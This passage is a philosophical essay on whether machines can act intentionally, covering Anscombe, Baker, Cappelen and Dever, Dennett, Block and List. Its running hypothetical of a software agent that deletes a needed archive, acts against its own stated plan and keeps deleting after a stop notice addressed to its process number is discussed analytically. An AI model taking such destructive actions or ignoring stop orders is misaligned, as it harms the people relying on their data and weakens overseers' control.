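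Michael Thompson defends the original thesis by appealing to how people normally make copies. Someone making ten copies checks the stack, and if only six are legible, he starts again from the seventh. He is making ten copies the whole time, and he knows it, just as someone can know that they are walking to the station before they get there. Thompson thinks that if Davidson's man has only one attempt, his writing is like buying a lottery ticket, and a person who buys a winning ticket does not win intentionally in Anscombe's sense. Schwenkler replies that this does not cover every case, because people sometimes need to find out whether they are succeeding *now*, not only whether they have finished.

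Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, give an example in which success is harder to attribute to luck. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, meaning he got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official turns at bat. The league average was .263. His hits came from years of practice and a great deal of control, so he seems to have got many of them intentionally. But he did not know while swinging that he was getting a hit, because he failed nearly two times out of three.

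They explain this by a difference between knowledge and intentional action. On a common view in epistemology, you know something only if you could not easily have been wrong about it. But you can do something intentionally even if you could easily have failed, as long as you had enough control. They think such cases are common. For example, a cook who hates mess cracks an egg without letting any run down the side of the bowl, which she often fails to do.

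One reply is that the knowledge is about probabilities. Carlotta Pavese suggests that someone who intentionally hits a target has a method they know is *likely enough* to work. Shepherd and Carter answer with a basketball player who thinks her shot has a 25 per cent chance of going in when the true figure is 50 per cent. If it goes in, she has scored intentionally, even though her belief about her chances was false.

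These examples seem decisive against the claim that people *always* know what they are intentionally doing, but they are weaker evidence against the idea behind it. Pujols may not know that he is getting a hit, but he knows that he is trying to get one, and that aim shapes his swing. In a 2019 book, Schwenkler also accepted that Anscombe's thesis has exceptions, but he thought they were unusual and that self-knowing action was still the paradigm. Shepherd and Carter think the exceptions are common and that the paradigm fits an idealized agent, such as an angel, better than it fits an animal.

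### Looking at the gauge

Even when people know what they are doing, they may need their senses to know it. Schwenkler argues that Anscombe modelled human agents too closely on God, who does not depend on existing materials. The man at the pump depends on a pipe. If it has a hole in it, he is not filling the tank, whatever he thinks. If it is unreliable but happens to be working today, he may be filling the tank intentionally without knowing it. But if someone warns him that the pipe often breaks and gives him a gauge that shows how much poison is in the water supply, he can know that he is filling the tank by seeing the level rise.

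The man with the gauge knows what he is doing by looking. Schwenkler argues that his knowledge is still practical, because he uses it to steer what he does. Anscombe would have divided his knowledge into practical knowledge of what he is doing and speculative knowledge of what is happening to the water. But he cannot know that he is filling the tank unless he knows that water is getting through, so his knowledge cannot be divided this way.

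In *I Do What Happens*, O'Connell (2020) tries to keep practical knowledge free of observation by appealing to skill. O'Connell argues that two recent interpretations of Anscombe, "Formalism" and "Normativism", fail to explain how practical knowledge can produce its object and still be non-observational, and that they leave out know-how. Skill does seem to explain many ordinary cases. A good typist knows which word she is typing without watching her fingers, because she knows how to type it. But no skill at pumping would tell the man whether the pipe had burst, and Pujols had as much skill as anyone. Schwenkler's view that knowledge is practical because of how the agent uses it, and may come partly from observation, fits these cases better.

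### What the thesis would ask of a machine

The software agent that deleted the archive acted only by issuing commands. Anscombe considered a similar human case, in which a man directs the construction of a building by giving orders. He neither sees the site nor receives reports, and relies on a superhuman imagination to keep track of what stage the work has reached. On Özaltun's reading, this man is the agent of the building, rather than the workers who carry the doors and pillars, because he decides what to do next and in what order. His body and senses are not what make him the agent, although Özaltun adds that Anscombe did not claim there could be an agent without them.

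Suppose the disk-space agent output a plan to delete the archive to free space, ran the command, and then output a report that it had done so. If it based the report on a log of the commands it had run, the report is like the detective's list, however accurate it is. The plan is like the shopper's list only if it guides what happens next. One test is whether the agent would have deleted a different file if someone had changed the plan to name that file. Another is whether, if the deletion had failed, the agent would have tried again or just changed the plan to match. If the agent would have run the same command whatever the plan said, the plan is more like the talk of the leaves.

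A machine could use a written plan the way the shopper uses his list, which he reads to find out what to buy rather than what he has bought. Language models make this slightly confusing because they take in their own earlier text at every step, so it might seem that they could learn what they are doing only by reading their outputs.

Guidance alone is a weak requirement, which even a thermostat meets by changing the room's temperature to match its setting. Anscombe's thesis requires a representation of what the system is doing *as a means to something*, as when Vashti cracks the egg to make a soufflé. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe’s Intention §32ff*, explains why lower-level monitoring would not be enough. Feedback from a person's muscles takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, while a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she will write before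 she starts. An internal model that predicts movements might be fast enough, but it would still not explain how she knows what she is doing under a broad description. People know that they are opening a window without knowing which muscles they are using. Newstead concludes that practical knowledge is knowledge of one's reasons for acting.

So far, the demand is *functional*, meaning that it concerns what a representation does in the system. An engineer with access to the mechanism could check whether anything in the machine does it. Schwenkler's account of the shopper suggests this reading, since it depends on what the man would do if he noticed the margarine, but Schwenkler leaves open whether having an aim is only a matter of such dispositions. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, who treat intentions as a kind of belief, have tried to fit practical knowledge into a causal theory of action,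 and such a theory could more easily apply to a machine. Shepherd and Carter would require less knowledge and more control, so on their view a machine would not need to know that it was succeeding.

Other philosophers think that practical knowledge needs a *subject*, someone who is aware of the action as their own. Li discusses an argument by Adrian Haddock that starts from Anscombe's example of a man who does not know that he is ringing a bell. Suppose he notices that someone is ringing it, realises that he is that person, and concludes that he is ringing it. He now knows what he is doing, but not in the way agents normally do, because he had to identify himself first. A software agent that found a deletion in a log, matched the process number to its own and reported "I deleted the archive" would be in the same position. Haddock thinks that in practical knowledge, a person's awareness of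 the bell and of themselves as ringing it are two sides of a single act. Li explains how this is possible using Jean-Paul Sartre's view that all consciousness of an object is also, without any further thought, consciousness of itself. If so, only something conscious could have practical knowledge.

That conclusion depends on Sartre's theory of consciousness, and the examples of the shopper and the detective do not establish it. A system could act without identifying itself for a much simpler reason. The plan "delete the archive" does not specify who should delete it, and a program that simply carries out its own plans can do so without working that out. A functionalist could say that this is enough for practical knowledge. Baker would disagree, because she argues that only something that can think of itself as itself can intend to act.

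## Does intending require a first-person perspective?

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, set out her case against machine intentions in three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent must be able to formulate intentions.
2. Formulating intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. Therefore, machines are not agents.

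The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Baker treated the link between agency and intention as a matter of definition. To link intention to the first person, she relied on the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda, who held that intending is a disposition to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A". This differs from predicting. A technician can predict that she will be late for a lecture without doing anything about it, but if she intends to be on time, the thought helps to get her there. She need not put the thought into words, but it has to connect the action with someone she thinks of as herself.

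Some intentions seem not to be about the agent, as when Jake intends Dan to go home. Baker replied that Jake must then intend to do something himself that will lead Dan to go, such as telling him to.

### The millionaire on the sheep farm

Baker used an invented case to show why a name cannot replace "I". Kidnappers hit J. Johnson, a multimillionaire, on the head and leave him in Vermont. He wakes with no memory of who he is and barely earns a living on a sheep farm, where he reads about the missing millionaire. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's financial empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not.

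He can hold either belief without the other, so they are different beliefs, even though both are about the same man. Replacing the name with a description would not make them the same belief, because he might not realise that the description fits him. This is what Baker meant by calling the first-person perspective irreducible.

The difference affects how people act. If the farmer wanted J. Johnson to telephone his bank, he would wait for J. Johnson to do it. The philosopher John Perry had made a similar point with the case of a messy shopper, which Cappelen and Dever discuss in *Acting Without Me*. Perry is making a mess in a supermarket, and he changes what he is doing only when he thinks "I am making a mess". Thinking that some shopper is making a mess would not have the same effect. Words like "I", "here" and "now" are *indexicals*, whose reference depends on who uses them, where and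 when. Perry concluded that the "I" in his thought was an *essential indexical*, because no other way of referring to him would explain why he changed his behaviour.

### What a machine's "I" lacks

Baker assumed for the sake of argument that computers can have thoughts. A computer can print sentences containing "I", and the word then refers to that computer. She compared this to a label on a bottle of poison that reads "Don't drink me". The word "me" refers to the bottle, but the bottle has no view of itself. She argued that no computer could have one either.

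Baker argued that programming a first-person perspective would require rules that lead from third-person facts to first-person thoughts, and that no such rules exist, even for people. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. Baker added that people need some first-person beliefs to reach any new belief about themselves, so nobody could have first acquired the perspective by inference.

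Baker seems right that nobody infers their way to a first-person perspective. But people have one, so there must be another way to get it. Children presumably acquire it as their brains develop and they interact with the world, and Baker gave no reason why a machine could not also acquire it without inference. Building or training a machine could give it states that play the role of "I"-thoughts. The rules in a language model, for example, govern arithmetic on numbers and do not derive an "I" from premises about the model.

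Her other argument is that self-conscious speakers are immune to one kind of error, mistaking someone else for themselves when they say "I". If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be wrong, since she could be having a mild heart attack. But it would make no sense to tell her that the heartburn is real and belongs to Ralph. Baker thought computers had no such immunity. She imagined a computer called Q that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q keeps the two apart when it uses their names, but whenever it uses "I", it gives the facts about R.

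This example shows only that Q misuses a word. Someone learning English who thought "I" meant "my neighbour" would give similar answers, and nobody would conclude that she lacked first-person thoughts. The immunity seems to come from how a system gets its information. Cappelen and Dever mention the idea that some faculties can deliver information only about oneself. For example, a laptop's battery sensor may report the wrong charge, but it cannot report another laptop's charge by mistake. Baker could reply that this depends on the wiring, whereas Smith's immunity is a matter of logic. But if surgeons connected Smith's nerves to Ralph's stomach, she could be wrong about whose stomach was causing the trouble. Logic would guarantee only that the burning *feeling* was hers, so the argument would depend on felt experience as well as on how "I" refers.

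### What would count as evidence?

Baker thought it was unreasonable to ask what a machine would have to do to show that it had a first-person perspective. In her view, we cannot list observable conditions that would be sufficient for anything, including a human being, to have that perspective unless the list already uses the language of self-consciousness. She added that this did not mean we could never be justified in attributing the perspective to a machine.

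This concession removes one way of supporting the premise that machines lack a first-person perspective, though it does not refute the premise. If no behaviour can prove that anything has the perspective, the absence of such proof for machines is not evidence that they lack it, because we have no such proof for people either. Baker recognised this, so she argued instead from the nature of programs and the use of "I". If those arguments fail, we should be agnostic about whether a machine could have the perspective.

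Baker considered and rejected agnosticism. She said that better hardware could justify attributing a first-person perspective to a computer only if a computer could be in a situation like J. Johnson's, which she thought was impossible. When a refrigerator defrosts itself, there is no difference between "genuine" self-defrosting and defrosting a refrigerator that is in fact itself. She thought the same was true of a computer that scans itself.

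Yet the disk-space agent could be in a situation much like J. Johnson's. Suppose it reads a notice that process 4127 must stop deleting files, but has not worked out that it *is* process 4127. It stores the notice correctly and carries on deleting. Later it compares the number with its own and stops. Baker could reply that it has only linked two names for one machine, but one of them is connected to what the agent does next in a way that the other was not. The sheep farm story illustrates this same difference, without showing what more, if anything, the farmer has.

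### Ducking without "I"

Even if machines lack a first-person perspective, they might not need one in order to act. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue that beliefs and desires with no first-person element can explain an action completely. In their example, someone is about to shoot François, who ducks under a table. The usual explanation includes the beliefs "I am François" and "I am about to be shot" and the desire that I not be shot. Cappelen and Dever leave these out:

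- François believes that François is about to be shot.
- He wants François not to be shot.
- He believes that if François ducks under the table, François will not be shot.
- François ducks under the table.

They think this explanation may be complete as it stands, though they do not claim that people always act this way. They are arguing against the claim that *every possible* action involves a first-person thought, which a single possible exception would refute.

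To show how such an action could come about, Cappelen and Dever describe an *action inventory model*. An agent has many intentions in the third person, such as that François duck or that the door be shut. It also has an inventory of actions it can perform. When an intention matches something in the inventory, the agent acts; otherwise the intention has no effect. A bystander might also want François to duck, but making François duck is not in the bystander's inventory. They offer the model as a proof of concept and think action without "I" could work in many other ways.

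José Luis Bermúdez objects that François would not duck if he believed he was not François. Cappelen and Dever reply that explanations of action assume normal conditions. Alex picks up a glass because she is thirsty and believes there is water in it. She would leave it alone if she believed that lifting it would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but the explanation of what she did does not have to mention torture. Similarly, an explanation does not have to mention a possible confusion about identity when nobody is confused.

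Bermúdez also asks why anyone would collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to them that they might have won. This case is harder to dismiss as abnormal, because people often have to work out which ticket, account number or job title is theirs. A software agent may have a process number, a user account and a model name, and messages it reads may refer to it by any of these. François never has to think about the connection between his name and his body because it is so familiar. But when the connection is uncertain, something has to link the description to the system that will act.

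### Which body should move?

Even if François needs no "I" to decide what to do, he may need it to move the right body. In Perry's example of using a fax machine, knowing where the buttons are in the building is not enough, because the user has to move his fingers a certain distance in a certain direction from *himself*.

Cappelen and Dever reply that an action can depend on a fact without the agent representing that fact. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation changes at a constant rate. Few players have beliefs about tangents, but they can catch the ball as long as their eyes and legs respond to it in the right way.

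Cappelen and Dever also describe a robot called Robbie, which uses cameras, microphones and satellite positioning to build a map centred on the centre of the earth. The map includes Robbie as just another object, labelled R. To put a book on a table, a program finds the book nearest to R, runs the motors to close the gap between R and the book, and then moves the book. Cappelen and Dever accept that at this stage Robbie may only be following commands. They then add target maps that represent how the world should be, and Robbie moves things to make the world match them. They see no reason to deny that Robbie now acts, even though nothing in it represents which object it is "in the first person".

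One could say that R *is* Robbie's "I", because the motors move the object labelled R and no other. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "first-person" just means "whatever is sufficient to produce action", then action does require it, but the claim is trivial. Either way, Baker has a problem. If R is not a first-person representation and Robbie acts intentionally, then intending does not require one. If R is a first-person representation because of what it does, then a machine can have one. Baker could still deny both that Robbie acts and that R is a first-person representation, but she would need to say what Robbie lacks.

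In another version of the objection, from Stephan Torre, David's trousers are on fire. He drops and rolls, while Susan runs for a fire extinguisher. The inventory model can explain why they act differently, because only David can make David roll. But suppose that, without knowing it, Susan has a wireless connection to the part of David's brain that controls his movements. She has the ability to make him roll and wants the fire out, yet she still does not make him roll. Cappelen and Dever's best answer is that habit makes the difference. We discover some of our abilities by flailing about as infants, and we get used to using them, whereas Susan has no practice in moving David. They also say that if David did not know he could roll, he and Susan would have all the same beliefs and would still act differently. This reply is less convincing, because David thinks "*my* trousers are on fire" and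 Susan does not.

In *Acting Without Me*, Cappelen and Dever use Apple as a real example. They argue that Apple buys materials and releases phones for reasons, but has no clear location or body to keep track of, and could even have a policy of never recording information about Apple. This is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that machines act, since they will probably also doubt that companies do, except through their staff. Robbie is a better example for this purpose because it has no people inside it.

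### A less demanding account of intention

Berkich (2018, *Machine Intentions*) thinks the problem with Baker's argument begins with her reliance on Castañeda. Berkich instead uses Davidson's causal account, which requires that a suitable desire and belief cause the action in the right way, but not that the agent think "I shall do A".

Baker could reply that the agent still has to believe that *she herself* will get what she wants by acting. Berkich answers that the belief only has to be *about* the agent, and that a machine can represent itself without being self-conscious. This requirement is too weak, because J. Johnson's belief that J. Johnson is wealthy is also about J. Johnson, but it does not lead him to spend the money. Berkich's answer seems to work only if he adds that the belief is connected to what the agent does, as the label R is connected to Robbie's motors.

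Berkich also argues that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds. This objection is unfair to Baker, who said that intentions need not be put into words and treated them as dispositions.

Berkich is more persuasive about programming. He compares Baker's picture of a computer to a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disc. Many machines get information that no programmer gave them, by using sensors, learning from trial and error or running programs that other programs wrote. Mission control told the Mars rovers *Spirit* and *Opportunity* where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose between routes themselves. Berkich calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort", but he admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

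Baker later allowed for simpler agents. Berkich explains that Baker came to distinguish a *robust* first-person perspective, which includes a concept of oneself, from a *rudimentary* one, which infants and many animals have. A dog that wants a bone digs where it buried one, reasoning from its own position without having to think about itself. Berkich suggests that this distinction might extend to machines, allowing them a minimal kind of agency. Baker's 1981 argument might then show only that machines are not agents in the full sense that adults are. A robust perspective could still matter for making a promise or feeling ashamed of breaking one.

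### Do actions disappear from the outside?

Baker's argument is about what a machine lacks, but Thomas Nagel (1986) raised a wider worry, that the outside view leaves no room for anyone's actions. In a passage reprinted as *Thomas Nagel on Free Will*, he wrote that actions seem to disappear when we think of the world objectively, as nerve impulses, chemical reactions and movements of bone and muscle. Adding sensations and feelings does not bring actions back, because the description still includes only things that happen. His solution was to treat action as a basic category, part mental and part physical, that we cannot reduce to anything else.

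Nagel said that the problem applies to other people's actions as well as one's own, and that the question of what action is arises even for a spider. He was not describing a difference between people and machines. If actions vanish from objective descriptions of both the technician and the software agent, that is no reason to think that only the technician acts.

Nagel was also not describing what people usually do when they attribute intentions from outside. A colleague who says "she's clearing some space" is observing the technician from outside, but is already using the idea of action, not describing nerves and muscles. If Nagel is right, a list of physical events will never *mean* the same as this remark, but the remark can still be true, and the colleague can have good evidence for it. To show that the same remark is false of the software agent, we would need a further reason to think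 that the agent does not act.

Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, contrasts two ways of understanding beliefs and desires, as *dispositions* and as *commitments*. A desire to smoke is a disposition if it is an urge, and a commitment if it is something the person thinks she ought to do. If she never acts on a supposed disposition, even in suitable conditions, we have reason to doubt that she has it, but she can repeatedly fail to live up to a commitment and still have it. Bilgrami does not discuss intentions, but his account extends naturally to them if, as Bratman holds, they are commitments too.

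Bilgrami argues that commitments cannot be dispositions, because someone could know all her dispositions to do something and still sensibly ask whether she ought to do it. He holds that the first-person point of view is distinct from the third-person one, and he is sceptical that states like belief can be reduced to anything else. If he is right, a complete record of what an agent tends to do would not be a statement of what it is committed to.

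But other people can still recognise a person's commitments. Bilgrami describes a woman who sincerely says that she believes she is healthy, although her friends can see that she is anxious about her health. In his view, she really is committed to the belief that she is healthy, but she also has a conflicting belief that she is unaware of. If she noticed her anxious behaviour, she would accept criticism for it and try to do better. This shows that she has the commitment, and her friends can find out whether she would respond this way.

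On this account, attributing a commitment differs from predicting behaviour because it involves holding someone to a standard. The attribution can also be mistaken. Suppose the disk-space agent outputs a plan to leave the archive alone and then deletes it. If an administrator points this out, a language model will very probably output an apology, which is weak evidence of commitment because apologies are common in the text it learned from. Better evidence would be the agent then checking its later commands against its plan and correcting them without prompting. Bilgrami allows that commitments may involve dispositions to try to do better, so calling this behaviour just another disposition would not be enough for him to deny that the agent had a commitment.

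## Is being predictable as an agent enough to be one?

Bilgrami thought that a full account of someone's dispositions would leave out what she is committed to. Daniel Dennett took a more permissive view of beliefs and desires. He argued that if we can predict something reliably and in detail by treating it as an agent, then it has beliefs and desires, and nothing more is required. On this view, many machines already have them.

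### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett (1971) asked in *Intentional Systems* how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances.

From the *physical stance*, the player predicts the computer's reply from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics, tracing the effects of a keystroke through the machine. This would work in principle, but the calculation is far too long to carry out. People mostly use the physical stance when something is wrong, as when they predict that the computer won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

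From the *design stance*, the player ignores the circuits and predicts the computer's moves from its program. Suppose the program lists the legal moves, scores the position each would lead to and plays the highest-scoring move. Someone with a copy of the program could work out its move on paper, and the prediction would be right as long as nothing broke. Dennett wrote that the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

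From the *intentional stance*, the player assumes that the program is well designed to win at chess, and asks which move would be most rational given its goals, the rules and the information it has. Suppose it could take a knight but would then lose a rook. The player predicts that it will leave the knight alone, because it "knows" about the danger to the rook and does not "want" to lose it. The player can predict this without knowing anything about the circuits or the code. The method fails if the program has a weakness, such as not looking far enough ahead to see the danger. It also rarely identifies a single move, but it can narrow dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

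In 1971 Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether a chess-playing computer *really* had beliefs, because its opponent makes the same predictions whether we call its states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and claimed that any system whose behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" by this strategy of attributing beliefs is a believer in the fullest sense. He called such things *intentional systems*, a name that comes from intentionality and not from intention, but he also described a chess program as performing intentional actions when it makes its moves.

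The word "voluminously" is meant to exclude cases like the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. But everyone knew that already, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power.

### Is the pattern in the system or in the observer?

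An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to think of it as wanting anything. Robert Nozick asked what would follow if Martians understood us equally well. They could predict every movement on Wall Street by calculating the paths of particles, and would never need to treat a broker as an agent. If being an agent means that an observer finds it useful to treat you as one, we would be agents to each other but not to the Martians.

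Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern even if they predicted exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he dialed to order 500 shares of General Motors. They would not see that the market would have reacted the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if someone else had placed it. We can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

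Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used a grid of 900 black and white dots to explain what makes a pattern real. The simplest way to transmit the grid is to send the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars with nine stray dots, sending a short rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Numbering 900 positions takes 10 bits, so the nine exceptions take about 90. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it.

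Dennett then applied this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough grid can contain a working computer, which could run a chess program. Anyone who knows the rule can predict every cell perfectly, but to predict the next chess move this way they would have to track trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised the chess program could instead predict the move by working out White's best one.

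The chess-playing pattern is still there when we know the rule and see every cell, just as a brain's patterns are still there when we describe it only as cells and chemicals. That doesn't show that the pattern amounts to intention. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if structures in the brain match them. Dennett argued against this by quoting Anscombe's remark that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning "describes an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". But the order that interested Anscombe includes the agent's own knowledge of what he is doing, so she would not have accepted that the chess program is an agent just because we can predict it as one.

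Real patterns can also overlap. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett saw no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern. Similarly, one observer might say that the disk-space agent wants to free space, and another that it wants to produce a report that satisfies the administrator. If both predict its commands well, Dennett's test may give no reason to prefer one description to the other.

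A further difficulty is that an interpreter can read a pattern into a system that doesn't have it. With a complicated enough code, someone could read a game of chess into the random motion of air molecules. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be enough to interpret it that way. The air would fail this test because the program would have to contain the whole game.

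### How much does a thermostat believe?

Predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as an agent works, at least a little, on surprisingly many things. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, and that you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. We can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. Many people think a test that counts such things as believers must be wrong.

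Dennett accepted the thermostat as an extreme and degenerate case, but he denied that it has beliefs about *heat*. Connected to a different sensor and switch, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it "believes" that something is too high or too low. He then imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and this particular room.

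This is a good answer to the complaint that Dennett treats thermostats and people alike. It also moves his view away from pure prediction, because the improvements require a more complicated mechanism. Dennett said as much. His test looks shallow, but he thought that passing it as well as people do severely limits what a system can be like inside.

### The right answers from a table

Ned Block's best-known argument against behavioural tests, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), concerns an imaginary machine that only looks up its replies. People go through every possible conversation of up to an hour between a judge and a machine, and keep those in which the machine's side is sensible. The machine stores these conversations. Whenever the judge types something, it finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and prints the next line. It would seem intelligent to the judge.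 Block concluded that two systems could match in everything they do, and everything they *would* do in other circumstances, while only one of them was intelligent.

Nobody could build this machine, because its table would be too large to store. Even with a vocabulary of a thousand words, there are 10^300 possible strings of a hundred words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Only a tiny fraction of those strings would be sensible, but even that fraction would be far too many. So a real machine of ordinary size that answers well on almost any subject can't be using Block's table. It must be exploiting regularities in language and the world, just as the short description of the dots exploits the bars.

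This protects behaviour as evidence of intelligence, but not as a definition of it. Block's machine only has to be possible to show that the right behaviour and intelligence are different things. We could also imagine a machine that runs a server from a table listing a command for every possible state of the server. Like the shopper who puts back the margarine, the machine would correct its mistakes, because the table would have an entry for the state each mistake produced. *Interrogating artificial agency* therefore argues that anyone judging whether a system is an agent has to consider its architecture as well as its behaviour. An engineer could look for an internal goal that affects many different commands. The table would contain no such goal, and changing what the machine pursued would mean rewriting the entries one at a time.

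### Does the stance need rationality?

Dennett thought we could not predict anything from a system's beliefs and desires without assuming it was rational, because otherwise we could not rule out that it would do something utterly stupid. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that attributing mental states is independent of attributing rationality.

In Datteri's example, a robot vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on and it turns towards the kitchen. One observer assumes that the robot wants to recharge, believes the docking station is in the kitchen and will do whatever is most rational. A second observer attributes the same desire and belief to the robot but relies on a rule that it turns towards a room if it wants to recharge and believes the docking station is there. Both make the same prediction, but the second observer could also use rules that no rational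 agent would follow, such as that a robot will come to believe "A" if it believes "if A then B" and "B". Datteri suggests calling the second observer's approach a *mentalistic design stance*, since it combines beliefs and desires with the mechanical regularity that people expect from designed things.

People can also assume that a system is rational without assuming that it has mental states. The psychologist John Anderson's *rational analysis* is a method for predicting behaviour by working out what would be best for a system with a given goal, environment and computing power. It doesn't require any assumption about how the system arrives at the behaviour. In this sense, a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room warm without desiring anything.

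Datteri also points out that Dennett openly declined to define rationality. This is a real gap, since two observers with different ideas of what is rational could take the intentional stance towards the same robot and expect different things. But Dennett also relies on rationality to work out what a system believes and wants. If the robot turns away from the kitchen, it may want to recharge and be acting irrationally, or it may believe that there is a better docking station in the dining room. An observer who sees only the behaviour needs some assumption about rationality to choose between these explanations. Examining the mechanism might show which rule the robot follows, without any need to assume that the rule is sensible.

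Datteri describes Dennett's theory as instrumentalist, meaning that the observer only treats the robot *as if* it had beliefs. That description fits the 1971 paper better than the later ones, in which Dennett called himself a mild realist.

### Will the pattern continue?

Some people who work on AI safety accept Dennett's account of what "agent" means but think it cannot support their predictions about what powerful systems will do in situations nobody has observed. If calling a system an agent means that the intentional stance has predicted its behavior well so far, the label gives no reason to expect that the stance will predict it well in new situations.

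Suppose the disk-space agent has worked on a hundred servers where nobody needed the old files. "It wants to free space without losing anything useful" and "it wants to delete large old files" predict the same commands on all of them. They predict different commands only on a server like the one in the story, where the backups depend on an old archive.

A defender of Dennett can require an interpretation to predict new cases as well as old ones. That is sensible, but the observer then needs a reason to think a particular interpretation will do so. Dennett gave such a reason for imaginary creatures on a distant planet: if natural selection shaped them, we can expect them to respond sensibly to common events in their environment. Training might give a similar reason for a language model, but only in situations like those it trained on. For other situations, the evidence has to come from testing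 the model in unfamiliar conditions or from studying how it works.

### Evidence of agency, not its definition

Dennett sometimes defines an agent as something that the intentional stance explains well. *Can AI systems have free will?*, by the philosopher Christian List, keeps Dennett's method but treats a good intentional explanation as evidence that a system really is an agent, in the way that a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Someone could have either the licence or the ability without the other. List's view therefore allows for Block's machine, which would give us misleading evidence of agency.

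List's subject is free will, which he thinks requires three things.

The first is *intentional agency*, the capacity to pursue goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. List agrees that a system can have this capacity even if it can also be described at a lower level, in terms of circuits or neurons.

The second condition is *alternative possibilities*, which a computer seems to lack if its state fixes what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one next step, while a broader description, such as "it has been told to free space and has found three large files", leaves several open. He thinks the broader level is the relevant one, because intentional explanations account for why an agent chose one option over others. Having more than one possible next step is not enough by itself, since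 a coin toss described broadly could also go either way. In List's account, the other two conditions have to distinguish a choice from a toss.

The third is *causal control*: the agent's intentional states must be the *difference-making causes* of what it does. For a mental state to be the difference-making cause of an action, two counterfactuals have to be true:

1. If the person did not have the mental state, they would not perform the action.
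2. If they had the mental state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform the action.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. If he had not intended to vote yes, his arm would have stayed down, and if he had intended it in a slightly different meeting, his arm would still have gone up. Whether he raises his arm does not depend in this way on the exact state of his neurons, because if a few of them had fired differently, he would still have had the same intention and raised his arm.

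An engineer could check both counterfactuals for a machine, but they do not solve Davidson's problem of deviant causation. If Davidson's climber had not wanted to be rid of the other man's weight, his grip would not have loosened. If the climber is a nervous person, the same desire would loosen his grip on other ropes too. Both counterfactuals are then true, but he still does not let go intentionally. List's third condition therefore needs something like the guidance that other philosophers have proposed.

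### Minecraft and the drone

In a 2025 article, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applied List's conditions to Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and to a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day drones. Earlier language-model agents that played Minecraft broke a given task into steps by following the game's recipes. *Voyager* (2023) describes an automatic curriculum, "driven by curiosity", that lets the agent explore without a fixed end point. Its long-term goal was "discovering as many diverse things as possible", according to *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023).

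In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela said both seem to meet all three conditions, and that we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them. He calls this *functional* free will and distinguishes it from *physical* free will. List rejects the distinction because it suggests that the functional kind is second-rate, and he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. List is also more cautious about current systems, and he offers a way to decide the question without claiming to have settled it.

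Voyager is the better of Martela's two examples, because people can observe what it does. Its developers gave it the goal, so finding the goal in its instructions proves little. We would have better evidence if Voyager found other routes to new discoveries when someone blocked the usual ones. The other example, a drone, is fictional, so nobody has had to predict its behavior, and it can show only how we should classify a drone that behaved as described.

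*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List stretches the concept of free will by reducing it to whatever explains behaviour well. This overlooks his distinction between evidence for free will and its definition. But the paper also argues that his three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because responsibility requires the freedom to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values. List can partly agree, since he too holds that moral responsibility requires more than free will.

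### Gravity and the thermostat again

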